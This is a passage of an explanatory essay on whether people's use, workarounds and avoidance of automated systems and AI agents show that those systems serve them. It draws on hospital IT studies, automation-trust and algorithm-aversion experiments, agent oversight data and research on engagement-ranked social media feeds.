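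This behaviour makes sense for the nurse, because the repair takes a few minutes and works at once, while a report takes time, may go nowhere and may draw attention to a broken rule. In Hirschman's terms, the nurse uses neither exit nor voice. Some workers don't think there is anything to report. A physician interviewed for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* said, "A lot will happen behind the scenes which no one will find out about", and thought that many people regard workarounds as part of the job. The review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* includes a study of nurses who avoided having to report errors by redefining what counted as an error.

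Blijleven and colleagues point out that when users work around problems, the designers don't see them and so can't fix them. Workers can also spread a workaround faster than anyone can study it. One physician at the Dutch hospital learned that a field built for the neonatal unit would let her add free text to her patient lists. She told others, who quickly copied her. Usage figures would have made the field look popular, but the neonatal staff complained that these users were cluttering the unit's records.

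Differences in how often people report problems can make the worse of two systems look better. Suppose one invoice agent causes 100 problems a month and another causes 20. If clerks report 5 percent of the problems with the first and half of those with the second, the finance director hears of five problems with the first agent and ten with the second. Users of the worse agent could easily report a smaller share of its problems, especially if they are busier or have given up expecting a fix.

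Surveys that ask directly about workarounds find many of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Paper-based workarounds still common for EHR users* reports that 43 percent of 2,554 primary care physicians in the US veterans' health system used workarounds to follow up test results. Of those physicians, 70 percent relied on paper, which would leave little trace in the record system.

### When the workaround defeats the system's purpose

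The main objection is that a system may frustrate users because it is working as intended. Suppose the invoice agent holds every payment above $10,000 until a second clerk approves it, and Ines starts splitting large invoices in two. The company added the delay to catch fraud, so removing it because Ines dislikes it would be a mistake, even though her workaround shows where the procedure slows her down.

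Hospitals have similar cases. At the Dutch hospital, staff had to renew a patient's do-not-resuscitate order at every readmission, sometimes as often as every week, and some didn't. Blijleven and colleagues judged that skipping the renewal saved time but made care less safe. Barcode scanning is also meant to protect patients. In one year at four of the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, 23,828 alarms about a mismatched drug or patient apparently led staff to change what they were doing. When a nurse scans a sticker on the cart, the patient loses some of that protection.

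The best evidence that this matters comes from van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*. Observers in Dutch hospitals watched nurses give 5,793 medications to 1,230 patients and noted workarounds and errors. According to *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, which uses the same data, the observation covered four hospitals and was disguised, so the nurses had less reason to behave unusually well. This design avoids the problem of silence because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting their own workarounds or mistakes.

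Nurses used a workaround in 66 percent of administrations. Most often they didn't scan at all, or didn't scan patients who had no wristband. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an error were 3.06 times as high with a workaround as without one (95 percent confidence interval, 2.49 to 3.78). If nurses made errors in 10 percent of administrations without a workaround, they would make errors in about 25 percent of those with one.

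The interval is narrow enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. But the study observed nurses and didn't assign anyone to use or avoid workarounds, so something else, such as time of day, may have caused both the workarounds and the errors. *Factors associated with workarounds* reports that the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high in the round between 6 and 10 p.m. as in the morning, and a tired or short-handed evening shift might make more mistakes even if it scanned everything. Statistical adjustment can account for such factors only if the researchers measured them well.

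There is also room for doubt because about 78 percent of the errors were omissions, in which the patient didn't get a drug at all. Skipping a scan could easily lead a nurse to give a drug to the wrong patient, but it's less clear how it would cause a missed dose. An omission might be better explained by the pharmacy never delivering the drug, which might also push a nurse into improvising.

The association also doesn't show that hospitals could prevent these errors by forbidding workarounds. A nurse can't scan a wristband that the patient isn't wearing, so strict enforcement might only delay the drug. Koppel and colleagues note that some workarounds help patients, as when a nurse gives an urgent drug without stopping to scan it. The prescribed procedure isn't guaranteed to be safer either. In the introduction to the thesis *Information technology and medication safety*, van der Veen (2018)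 cites a review in which three studies found significantly fewer errors after hospitals introduced barcodes and one found significantly more.

The objection and the workaround view are compatible, since they concern different people's purposes. The sticker on the cart is good evidence that the system doesn't suit the nurse's round, and it may also endanger the patient. But if the objection is right, we can't conclude that part of a system should go just because workers avoid it. For an AI agent, the equivalent mistake would be to treat every bypassed approval or confirmation as a sign that the agent had misunderstood its users.

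### Watching people use agents

Shome and colleagues studied OpenAI's Operator and Manus, another general-purpose agent, using a method close to the hospital researchers'. Each of the 31 participants, none of whom had used an agent before, attempted two tasks, with 20 minutes for each, and talked through what they were thinking. The tasks included planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a short talk, and working out how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The study didn't compare using the agents with doing the tasks unaided, so it can't show whether the agents saved effort, but it does show where people had difficulty and what they did next.

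In some cases the agent misread what the person wanted. One participant asked for a presentation about bats, got a series of pictures with hardly any text, and concluded that the agent had taken them for an expert who could talk without notes. Others typed only the first step of a task, meaning to give the agent the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. These are failures to follow user intent, because doing the same work more skilfully wouldn't have helped.

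Other failures were about competence. Manus made up courses for a participant who wanted real ones. Operator often froze while trying to reach online presentation software, possibly because the websites had bot protection, in which case the websites were partly responsible.

The participants' responses are harder to classify. When the agent's first attempt was poor, several thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask for changes. One had watched Manus take what seemed like longer to remove a block of text than to create the other seven slides. Starting again suggests that people doubt the agent's ability to edit, but it doesn't show whether the first draft was poor because the agent misunderstood the request or because it did the work badly. A usage log would also count the restart as a second task, which could make a frustrated user look enthusiastic.

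Many participants wanted to choose their own flights because each preference depended on the others. A stop might be acceptable at one time of day and not at another, or worth it for the frequent flyer miles. Explaining all that to the agent would have been more work than choosing a flight. Taking back that part of the task is a workaround, and it shows that the problem was the effort of giving the instruction, not how the agent understood it or carried it out. One participant didn't want to hand over a Google login, a separate objection that could arise even with an agent that did everything right.

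The participants also couldn't reliably tell what had gone wrong. Of the 31, 14 encountered at least one operational error, and many people who used Operator didn't notice that it had failed, because it stopped without an error message. Some blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Average usability scores still ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task. Shome and colleagues accept that novelty may partly explain these scores. A company that relied on satisfaction scores, or waited for complaints, would have missed much of what the researchers observed.

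### Redone and rejected work

Coding agents leave better evidence than most agents, because developers review their work in public or semi-public records. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had written by August 2025. For 33,596 of these, from more popular projects, it also includes reviewers' verdicts, their comments on particular lines, later changes to the code and a history of events such as merging and closing.

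A reviewer's comment can show which kind of failure they saw. If they write that the project never wanted a new settings page, the agent probably misread the request, but if they write that the page crashes when a field is empty, the agent built the right thing badly. A pull request closed without comment supports neither conclusion, because the maintainers may have fixed the problem themselves or may not want the feature from anyone. The 33,596 pull requests have only 28,875 review verdicts, so some have none. Li and colleagues label each pull request by purpose, such as a bug fix or a new feature, but not by reason for rejection, and they leave the common patterns of failure for other researchers to study.

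According to studies that Li and colleagues cite, people often rejected updates and repairs from older, simpler bots because the bots sent too many, raised false alarms or produced brittle patches. False alarms and brittle patches are failures of quality, but a large number of updates may be unwelcome even if each one is correct. None of these reasons suggests that a bot misunderstood a request, but these bots mostly responded to fixed triggers. Agents that act on instructions in ordinary language have many more opportunities to misunderstand.

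Rewriting is similarly ambiguous unless someone compares the two versions. If Ines changes the account the agent posted freight to, she may be correcting an error or following a preference she never mentioned to it. If she makes a blunt email polite, the agent may have got the purpose right and the tone wrong. A reviewer needs both her request and her correction to tell whether the agent departed from what she asked.

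Abandonment reveals even less. Li and colleagues also cite research which found that developers were commonly frustrated with AI tools but rarely abandoned them for that reason. If that holds for agents, a low abandonment rate is poor evidence that an agent serves its users, and a company would learn more from the work that people redo while they keep using it.

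## The case that use and avoidance follow trust more than merit

The agent's original entries may be just as good as the versions Ines retypes, and Ruth, who never corrects a posting, may have let dozens of wrong ones through. Automation researchers have seen both patterns for decades in cockpits, control rooms and laboratories. Their explanation is that people decide whether to rely on a machine by weighing their trust in it against their trust in themselves, and they can be wrong about either. If so, a usage log is a better guide to what workers believe about an agent than to how good the agent is.

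### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms common in this research. One of them, *use*, is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, as when a pilot turns on the autopilot to cruise and takes over to land.

*Misuse* is relying on automation more than its performance warrants. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew didn't intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least 24 hours before it ran aground. *Disuse* is using automation less than its performance warrants. Lee and See describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

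Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate a task without enough regard for how this will affect the people who work with the system. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the 1995 air crash near Cali, Colombia, which arguably involved abuse as well as misuse. The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon ahead of them, near Cali. The flight computer listed the matching beacons, and the first was in Bogotá, behind them. The crew chose the first entry out of habit, and the aircraft began turning towards Bogotá and hit a mountain. The crew trusted the list too much, but its designers had made that mistake easy.

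Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. If the finance director automates every posting and leaves the clerks to watch a screen for rare mistakes, their attention will wander and they will accept nearly everything. The acceptance rate will then partly reflect the director's decision, so a manager can't read it simply as the clerks' opinion of the agent.

### How an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms

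According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse. These alarms often arise because designers ignore the base rate (how common the problem is) when deciding how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer real cases.

Imagine that the invoice agent also flags possible forgeries. It catches 90 percent of forged invoices and wrongly flags only 1 percent of genuine ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

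P(forged given an alarm) = (0.90 × base rate) / (0.90 × base rate + 0.01 × (1 − base rate))

For 10,000 invoices, the same detector gives these results:

| Forged invoices | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |

In the first row, the detector classifies 99 percent of the invoices correctly, but 11 out of 12 alarms are false. Clerks in that department would override far more alarms than clerks using the same software in a department with many forgeries. All of those overrides could be correct, but only a review of the individual cases would show whether they were.

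The problem starts when clerks stop checking the alarms, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. At ten minutes per alarm, checking all 109 would take about 18 hours, or two hours for each forgery found. If a typical forgery would cost the company thousands of dollars, the checks are worth the time, and ignoring the alarms is disuse.

The designers could make the detector stricter, so that it flags 0.1 percent of genuine invoices and catches 7 of the 10 forgeries. It would then raise about 17 alarms, 7 of them correct. Clerks would probably take these alarms more seriously and override fewer of them, even though the detector would be no better at telling forged invoices from genuine ones and would miss two more forgeries. Trust can also change while the alarms stay the same. Dzindolet and colleagues cite research that reduced the cry-wolf effect by telling people how trustworthy an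 alarm was.

### When reliance tracks capability

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust is the expectation that a machine or person will help you achieve your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. It influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because a clerk may trust the agent but be too busy to set it up, or find that setup takes more effort than the agent saves.

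Lee and See define *calibration* as how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and distrust disuse. They also describe *resolution*, how much trust changes when capability changes, and *specificity*, how far trust attaches to particular functions rather than to the whole system.

When workers misjudge an agent's accuracy, a manager may learn little from whether they use it. Suppose one agent posts 95 percent of invoices correctly and another posts 75 percent. A clerk who believes both get about 85 percent right will use them equally, so the manager can't infer from her use which agent she has (the likelihood ratio is 1). A clerk who puts them at 75 and 55 percent is too pessimistic, but would choose the better one if she had both. However, most companies offer only one agent and the old way of working. If this clerk thinks she gets 80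 percent right by hand, she will refuse either agent, so the manager can't infer from her refusal which one she was offered.

Low specificity causes a different problem. If the emails to suppliers made Tomasz distrust the whole agent, his leaving it may be fair evidence about its emails, but it is poor evidence about how well it matches invoices to orders.

### Three sources of wrong reliance

In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) identify three ways people come to rely on a machine too much or too little. They may not recognise that they can choose between using the machine and doing the task by hand. They may misjudge how well either option would serve them. Or they may knowingly choose the option with the worse expected outcome.

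The simplest explanation for not using an agent is that the worker doesn't know it's an option. Graham may process credit notes by hand because nobody told him that the agent handles them, yet he would look like a sceptic on a usage dashboard.

People can misjudge a machine before they have used it. Dzindolet and colleagues told students they would have an imperfect helper for 200 trials of a detection task and asked how many errors it would make. Students who expected an automated aid predicted 14 on average, while those who expected help from another person predicted 46. People also tend to overrate their own ability. In the 2001 framework, whether people use an aid depends on how they rate its ability against their own, so improving an agent will win users only if they come to see it as better than themselves.

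The detection task used about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base. About half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. Students saw each slide for three-quarters of a second and had to judge whether a soldier was present. The aid was a program called a "contrast detector", which gave its own answer for each slide.

In one experiment, students saw the detector's verdict before they answered. They knew that it was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on their group. They answered wrongly 27 percent of the time when the detector was wrong and 13 percent of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues take this to mean that, at every level of reliability tested, students were more likely to accept the detector's mistakes than to reject its correct answers.

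In other experiments, students answered first and saw the detector's verdict afterwards. At the end, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the detector had made. Students then chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the detector's on ten random trials. Each correct answer earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Of the students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81 percent still chose their own answers.

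Students therefore relied too much on the aid in one arrangement and too little in the other. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, because a verdict that comes first can replace the effort of looking. They call this evidence indirect because it compares separate studies. The studies also measured reliance differently, trial by trial in one case and through a single choice about rewards in the other. Still, the result is a reason to interpret acceptance rates cautiously. An agent that drafts postings for clerks to approve resembles the first arrangement, and one that comments on finished postings resembles the second, so a company might turn misuse into disuse by changing the order of the screens.

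Some students relied on themselves for reasons other than performance. In one experiment, nearly a quarter said they trusted the detector less than themselves, but others felt obliged to rely on their own work. About 17 percent of students with an automated aid gave this kind of reason, compared with 44 percent of those with a human aid. One wrote that being rewarded for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". The researchers also suspect that relying on oneself gives a feeling of control. Ines may retype correct entries for similar reasons, and a clerk who fears for her job may avoid an agent she knows is accurate.

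### What people do after they see a machine err

People who expect an automated aid to be nearly perfect are likely to be disappointed. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues reported three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Students with little experience of an aid considered it trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted. A company could therefore increase the use of a poor agent by explaining to workers why it might err.

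Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested what happens when people can compare a machine's errors with their own. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants acted as admissions officers. They used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how real MBA students had ranked against their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

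Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and learned how accurate they were, another saw the model's results for 15 applicants, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The bonus paid $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

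The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Confidence in the model averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale among those who had seen only its results, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

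Two of the later studies asked people to rank US states by number of airline passengers. People's errors were 90 to 97 percent larger than the model's in that task, compared with 15 to 29 percent larger in the MBA task. Across all five studies, 83 percent of the participants who saw both the model and the human make forecasts saw the model do better, yet participants who saw both were among the least likely to bet on the model. The effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so attachment to one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

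In the smaller airline study, the effect wasn't statistically significant among people who had seen the model win. In the larger one, with 1,036 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among these people, 63 percent of those who hadn't seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. A shift of that size is modest, but in a workplace it could reduce usage of a good tool even if the tool's quality stayed the same.

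The larger study also shows that learning something true can lead people to make worse choices. The control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly. People who had watched it expected 15 or 16, which was closer to the actual figure of 6. But they were less willing to use the model, even though it was still much better at the task than they were.

These participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Workers can usually edit what an agent produces, so they may be less averse to it than the earlier experiments suggest. Ines may be willing to use the agent only because she can correct it. If so, removing that ability would reduce overrides but also lead her to stop using the agent.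 *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion, found a modest overall effect of 0.23.

### People who prefer the algorithm

Aversion is not people's usual starting point. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise the guess. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true figure. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. The researchers then calculated

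weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The weight given to advice is 0 for someone who ignores it and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. It averaged 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a human. People also gave more weight to the algorithm when forecasting the popularity of songs and predicting whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

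In another experiment, which borrowed the airline task, 88 percent of participants preferred to stake their bonus on the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66 percent preferred it over their own. These participants had not seen the algorithm err, so the result is consistent with the findings on aversion. If people start with high trust and lose it when they first see mistakes, a dashboard would show strong early adoption followed by a decline, even for an agent that deserved steady use.

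The preference for algorithms doesn't make usage a better measure of merit either. The advice was identical in both groups, so the label alone changed how much people relied on it. When Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people recruited online, the professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and they made less accurate forecasts than the lay participants when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy comparison rests on only three forecasts, but it is a reason not to assume that senior staff who avoid an agent have judged it correctly.

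Two recent meta-analyses suggest that attitudes to AI vary a lot around the average. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a normal curve, a random person responding to a human would be more favourable than a random person responding to AI about 56 percent of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance depends strongly on context and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. They studied consumers, who are freer than most employees to decline to use AI.

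MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises the other analysis, in which Qin and colleagues examined 163 studies. People tended to prefer AI only when they thought it more capable than humans and didn't think the decision called for personal treatment. Capability therefore affects use, but only as people perceive it. People also favoured AI more in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour, so workers could express more enthusiasm for an agent in an employer's survey than they show in their use of it.

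### Approvals and interruptions

Most of these experiments asked people to accept or reject a single judgement. An agent may take dozens of steps, and its user can decide how closely to watch them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this oversight changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

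Experienced users approve more of the agent's actions automatically, but they also interrupt it more often. This probably reflects a change in how they supervise the agent rather than both more trust and more distrust, since people who approve each action in advance seldom need to interrupt. For example, two developers might each object to eight of the agent's actions. One approves actions by hand, refuses those eight and never interrupts. The other approves everything automatically and interrupts eight times. They have the same complaints, but a count of interruptions would include only the second developer's.

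Automatic approval can increase for reasons unrelated to trust. When Anthropic collected these figures, Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the increase may come from people changing a setting to match their preferences. By August 2026, the default was a mode in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look harmful (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). An employer that compared approvals before and after this change could see a jump in apparent trust that came from the new default rather than from its developers' choices. Developers who distrusted the agent may also have left before they reached 750 sessions, which would raise the average rate of automatic approval among those who remained.

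Users interrupt the agent for equally mixed reasons. Claude, the model behind the agent, sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14 percent, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5 percent they had changed their requirements. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input however good the agent is.

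Data from Anthropic's staff give better evidence of trust following merit. Between August and December 2025, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and Anthropic sells the product, so some caution is warranted. But the success rate is still useful, because fewer interventions alone could equally have meant that staff had stopped checking.

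### Whether practice makes behaviour more informative

Someone who trusts adoption figures can reply that Ruth has processed thousands of invoices, while the MBA forecasters saw 15 applicants, and that trust formed over months should be more accurate than trust formed in an hour. Some evidence supports this. Dzindolet and colleagues report that students were less likely to underuse the contrast detector when they received feedback on its superior performance, whether after every trial or at the end. If feedback brings trust closer to capability, an experienced worker's decision to keep or drop an agent is stronger evidence of whether it serves them than a beginner's decision is.

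Practice doesn't guarantee this, though. In Lee and Moray's experiments, participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to automation, and one subsystem failed periodically. Participants rarely changed their choice during a session, even after a failure. Some preferred manual control and others preferred automation, and their choices were related to how they rated the automation's ability compared with their own.

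Experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suggest that people notice changes in a machine's performance more readily than its level. Participants performed two flight-simulation tasks by hand while automation handled a third, a monitoring task. They relied on the automation too much when its accuracy stayed constant, whether at 87.5 percent or 56.25 percent, but relied on it appropriately when its accuracy switched between these levels every ten minutes. In a further study, people who had only the automated task to watch didn't over-rely on it. A busy clerk would therefore have trouble noticing that a steadily mediocre agent is mediocre.

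With practice, people also learn only about the results they see. Developers can run code to find out whether it works, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Suppliers call Ruth when they haven't been paid, which should keep her trust in the agent's payments in line with how reliable they are. But after six months she may trust its freight postings as much as she did in the first week.

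Workers who stop using the agent also stop getting feedback on it. Ruth will notice if the agent gets better at matching invoices, but if the vendor fixes it in the second month so that it no longer emails the wrong suppliers, Tomasz won't find out unless someone tells him. His absence from the log in the sixth month is therefore evidence about the agent he tried in the first week.

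## The case that heavy use can go against what users want

Studies of recommender systems give reason to doubt that heavy use shows a machine serves its users, even when they judge it correctly, which is the concern of research on trust. Ruth may know exactly what a video app offers, watch it for forty minutes on the bus home, and wish afterwards that she had read her book. The app's log would record the same forty minutes whether she enjoyed them or regretted them.

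Platforms also use these logs to decide what to show people next. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preference, because it treats what people do as a sign of what they want to see. This improves the feed if people linger only over things they value. But if they also linger over things they don't value but can't resist, each round of tuning can make the feed worse for them while the company's figures improve.

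### A model of a user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how heavy use can go against what users want, even on a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

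In their model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time and has two decision-makers inside them, one impulsive and one deliberate. The impulsive one reacts first. If an item appeals to it, the user moves straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the deliberate one decides whether to stay. The deliberate one also decides whether to open the app in the first place, based on an accurate estimate of how good a visit will be on average. Four quantities determine what happens:

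- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate side while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing during that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate side still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. During the first, the deliberate side is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item leaves the user better off by v − W. The second phase starts when the deliberate side has had enough. The impulsive side may keep the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the phases together gives

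expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) adds to the length of the visit and, multiplied by W, reduces welfare. If expected welfare would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, so visit length and welfare are both zero.

Suppose that W is 1 and that the original feed has v = 3, q = 0.8 and no impulsive pull. The platform could change it in several ways:

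| Version of the feed | v | q | p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Much harder to put down | 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 3 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

As the feed becomes harder to put down, visits grow from 5 items to 9 and then 14, while welfare falls from 10 to 6 and then 1. A platform that always chose the version people used most would keep making the feed harder to put down until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only the feed's pull changes, the version with the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit. In this example, that version has a p of about 0.91 and visits of 15 items.

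A feed that holds real interest for longer also lengthens visits, but it doubles the user's welfare. Someone who only saw visits grow to 9 or 10 items couldn't tell whether the user was much better or much worse off.

The padded feed has no impulsive pull, but it doubles the length of visits and halves the user's welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would be enough. They prove that, in their model, the version people use most can be worse for them than another only if it has more impulsive pull, or if it holds their interest longer with less valuable items.

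More pull can leave users better off, because a gripping item may also be a good one. If each item in the example were worth 3 + p, welfare would rise to about 11.5 at p = 0.55 and then fall. The platform therefore can't solve the problem by removing everything people find hard to put down.

### What would tell good use from bad

To tell these cases apart, the platform needs data other than the length of visits. It could ask people how long they had meant to stay. Users of the second version in the table would want 5 items and see 9, so they would regret about four-ninths of their use. The platform could also suggest a break partway through a visit. People who are still interested will carry on, and those who are there only on impulse will have a chance to leave. If many people leave at the break, the feed is probably keeping many of its users there on impulse.

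Counting active users also helps show whether heavy use reflects what users want. People differ in what else they could be doing, so a feed that becomes harder to put down will drive some users away and increase the average time spent by those who remain.

Satisfaction surveys would show the platform that the second version of the feed is worse than the original only if it compared average satisfaction between the two. Checking whether people are happier after longer visits would not reveal the problem, because they are happier after longer visits even in the second version. Expected welfare in that version is 1.5 plus half the number of items, since a long visit is partly a sign that the user stayed interested.

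Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of the user's deliberate side as the user's actual preferences, so impulsive enjoyment has no value in their model unless the deliberate side also values it. This is a judgement, and someone who planned to read but laughed at videos for forty minutes may not agree that they lost out. The model shows only that use and welfare can diverge, not how often they do.

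### How much use people regret

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking on 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with its engagement-based feed. But people rated that feed's tweets only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its political tweets also expressed much more anger.

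This evidence against engagement is weaker than people sometimes assume, because participants still preferred the algorithm overall. The study also covered only the top of each feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. A newer experiment suggests that platforms can rely less on engagement ranking without making the product worse. Northwestern University (2026) reports that researchers tested a feed that gave less prominence to extremely frequent posters and toxic posts, and surveyed users weekly. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much.

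In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how much time people would rather have spent elsewhere, which ratings can't show, by letting them limit their own use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits that took effect the next day and that they usually couldn't override on the spot. Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 78 percent set limits that constrained them and kept them through the final weeks. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks.

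People who wanted to use their phones that much would have no reason to set these limits. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. In another part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments and was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks. This suggests that some use is habitual, and that using a phone now leads to more use later.

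Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The 22-minute reduction is more certain, because the 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how habits build up. Both figures might be lower for people who had access to time limits but weren't guided through setting them, as participants were in the surveys.

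The effect also varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They stress that overuse doesn't mean social media harms people overall, because someone can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot from it. They estimate that people would have chosen about two-thirds of their use in advance. Heavy use of these apps is therefore some evidence that people value them, but a poor measure of how much.

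### Using a product you wish did not exist

People can also use a product willingly, with no lapse of self-control, and still wish it had never existed. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 US college students were asked how much money they would need to turn off an app for four weeks. Real payments could depend on the answers, so students had a reason to be honest.

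On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to turn the app off while everyone else kept using it. They wanted $39 if the researchers were also asking other participants at their university to turn it off. But they would have paid $24 to have it turned off for all participants at the university, including themselves. Instagram users wanted $47 and $37 in the first two cases and would have paid $6 in the third.

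Someone who is happy to see TikTok disappear from campus can therefore have a good reason to open it every day. Among users who wanted the apps gone but kept using them, 40 percent on TikTok and 76 percent on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues point out in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) that the usual measure of consumer benefit misses this because it takes everyone else's use as given. A usage log also takes everyone else's use as given, so it misses this too.

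The size of the effect is uncertain. Although 60 percent of TikTok users attached a negative value to its presence on campus, only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, 46 percent attached a negative value and 57 percent preferred a world without it. The participants were all students, who may care more than most people about what their friends are watching. But only 5 percent wanted a world without a maps app, which has no social side, so the students weren't just expressing a general dislike of technology.

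### Worse results, more searches

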